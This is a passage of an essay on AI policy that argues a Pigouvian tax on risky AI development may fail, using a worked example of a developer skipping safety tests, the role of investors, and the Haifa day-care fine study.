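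AI differs from other industries in how much a company can gain by leading the market. Suppose that leading is worth $1 trillion, and that skipping a set of safety tests raises a developer's chance of leading by two percentage points. Skipping the tests then has an expected value of $20 billion to the developer. If it also adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the Pigouvian tax is $10 billion. The developer skips the tests and pays the tax, because it still expects to come out $10 billion ahead.

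Society may still lose from this decision, as it did when laboratory B hurried to take sales from laboratory A. If $18 billion of the developer's $20 billion gain comes from rivals, the benefit to society is only $2 billion, compared with $10 billion of expected harm. The tax would have to exceed $20 billion, twice the expected harm, to change the decision.

Investors make the problem worse, because a developer without profits can pay the tax with money raised from people who hope to share the prize. A tax that would close an ordinary company with the same revenue might only dilute the stakes of an AI developer's existing shareholders. The tax starts to work when investors doubt that the prize justifies paying it, so the rate needed to change behaviour could rise and fall with the stock market even if the danger stayed the same.

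Charging people for harm can also weaken their sense that they shouldn't cause it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

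This was one small fine, and a large one might well have made parents arrive on time. Companies are also more used to comparing costs than parents are. But some people at AI companies argue for caution because they think recklessness is wrong, and a tax could weaken their case, since a manager could reply that the company has already paid for the risk. A government could make that reply less convincing by taxing ordinary risks and banning the worst ones, so that companies couldn't pay to take them.
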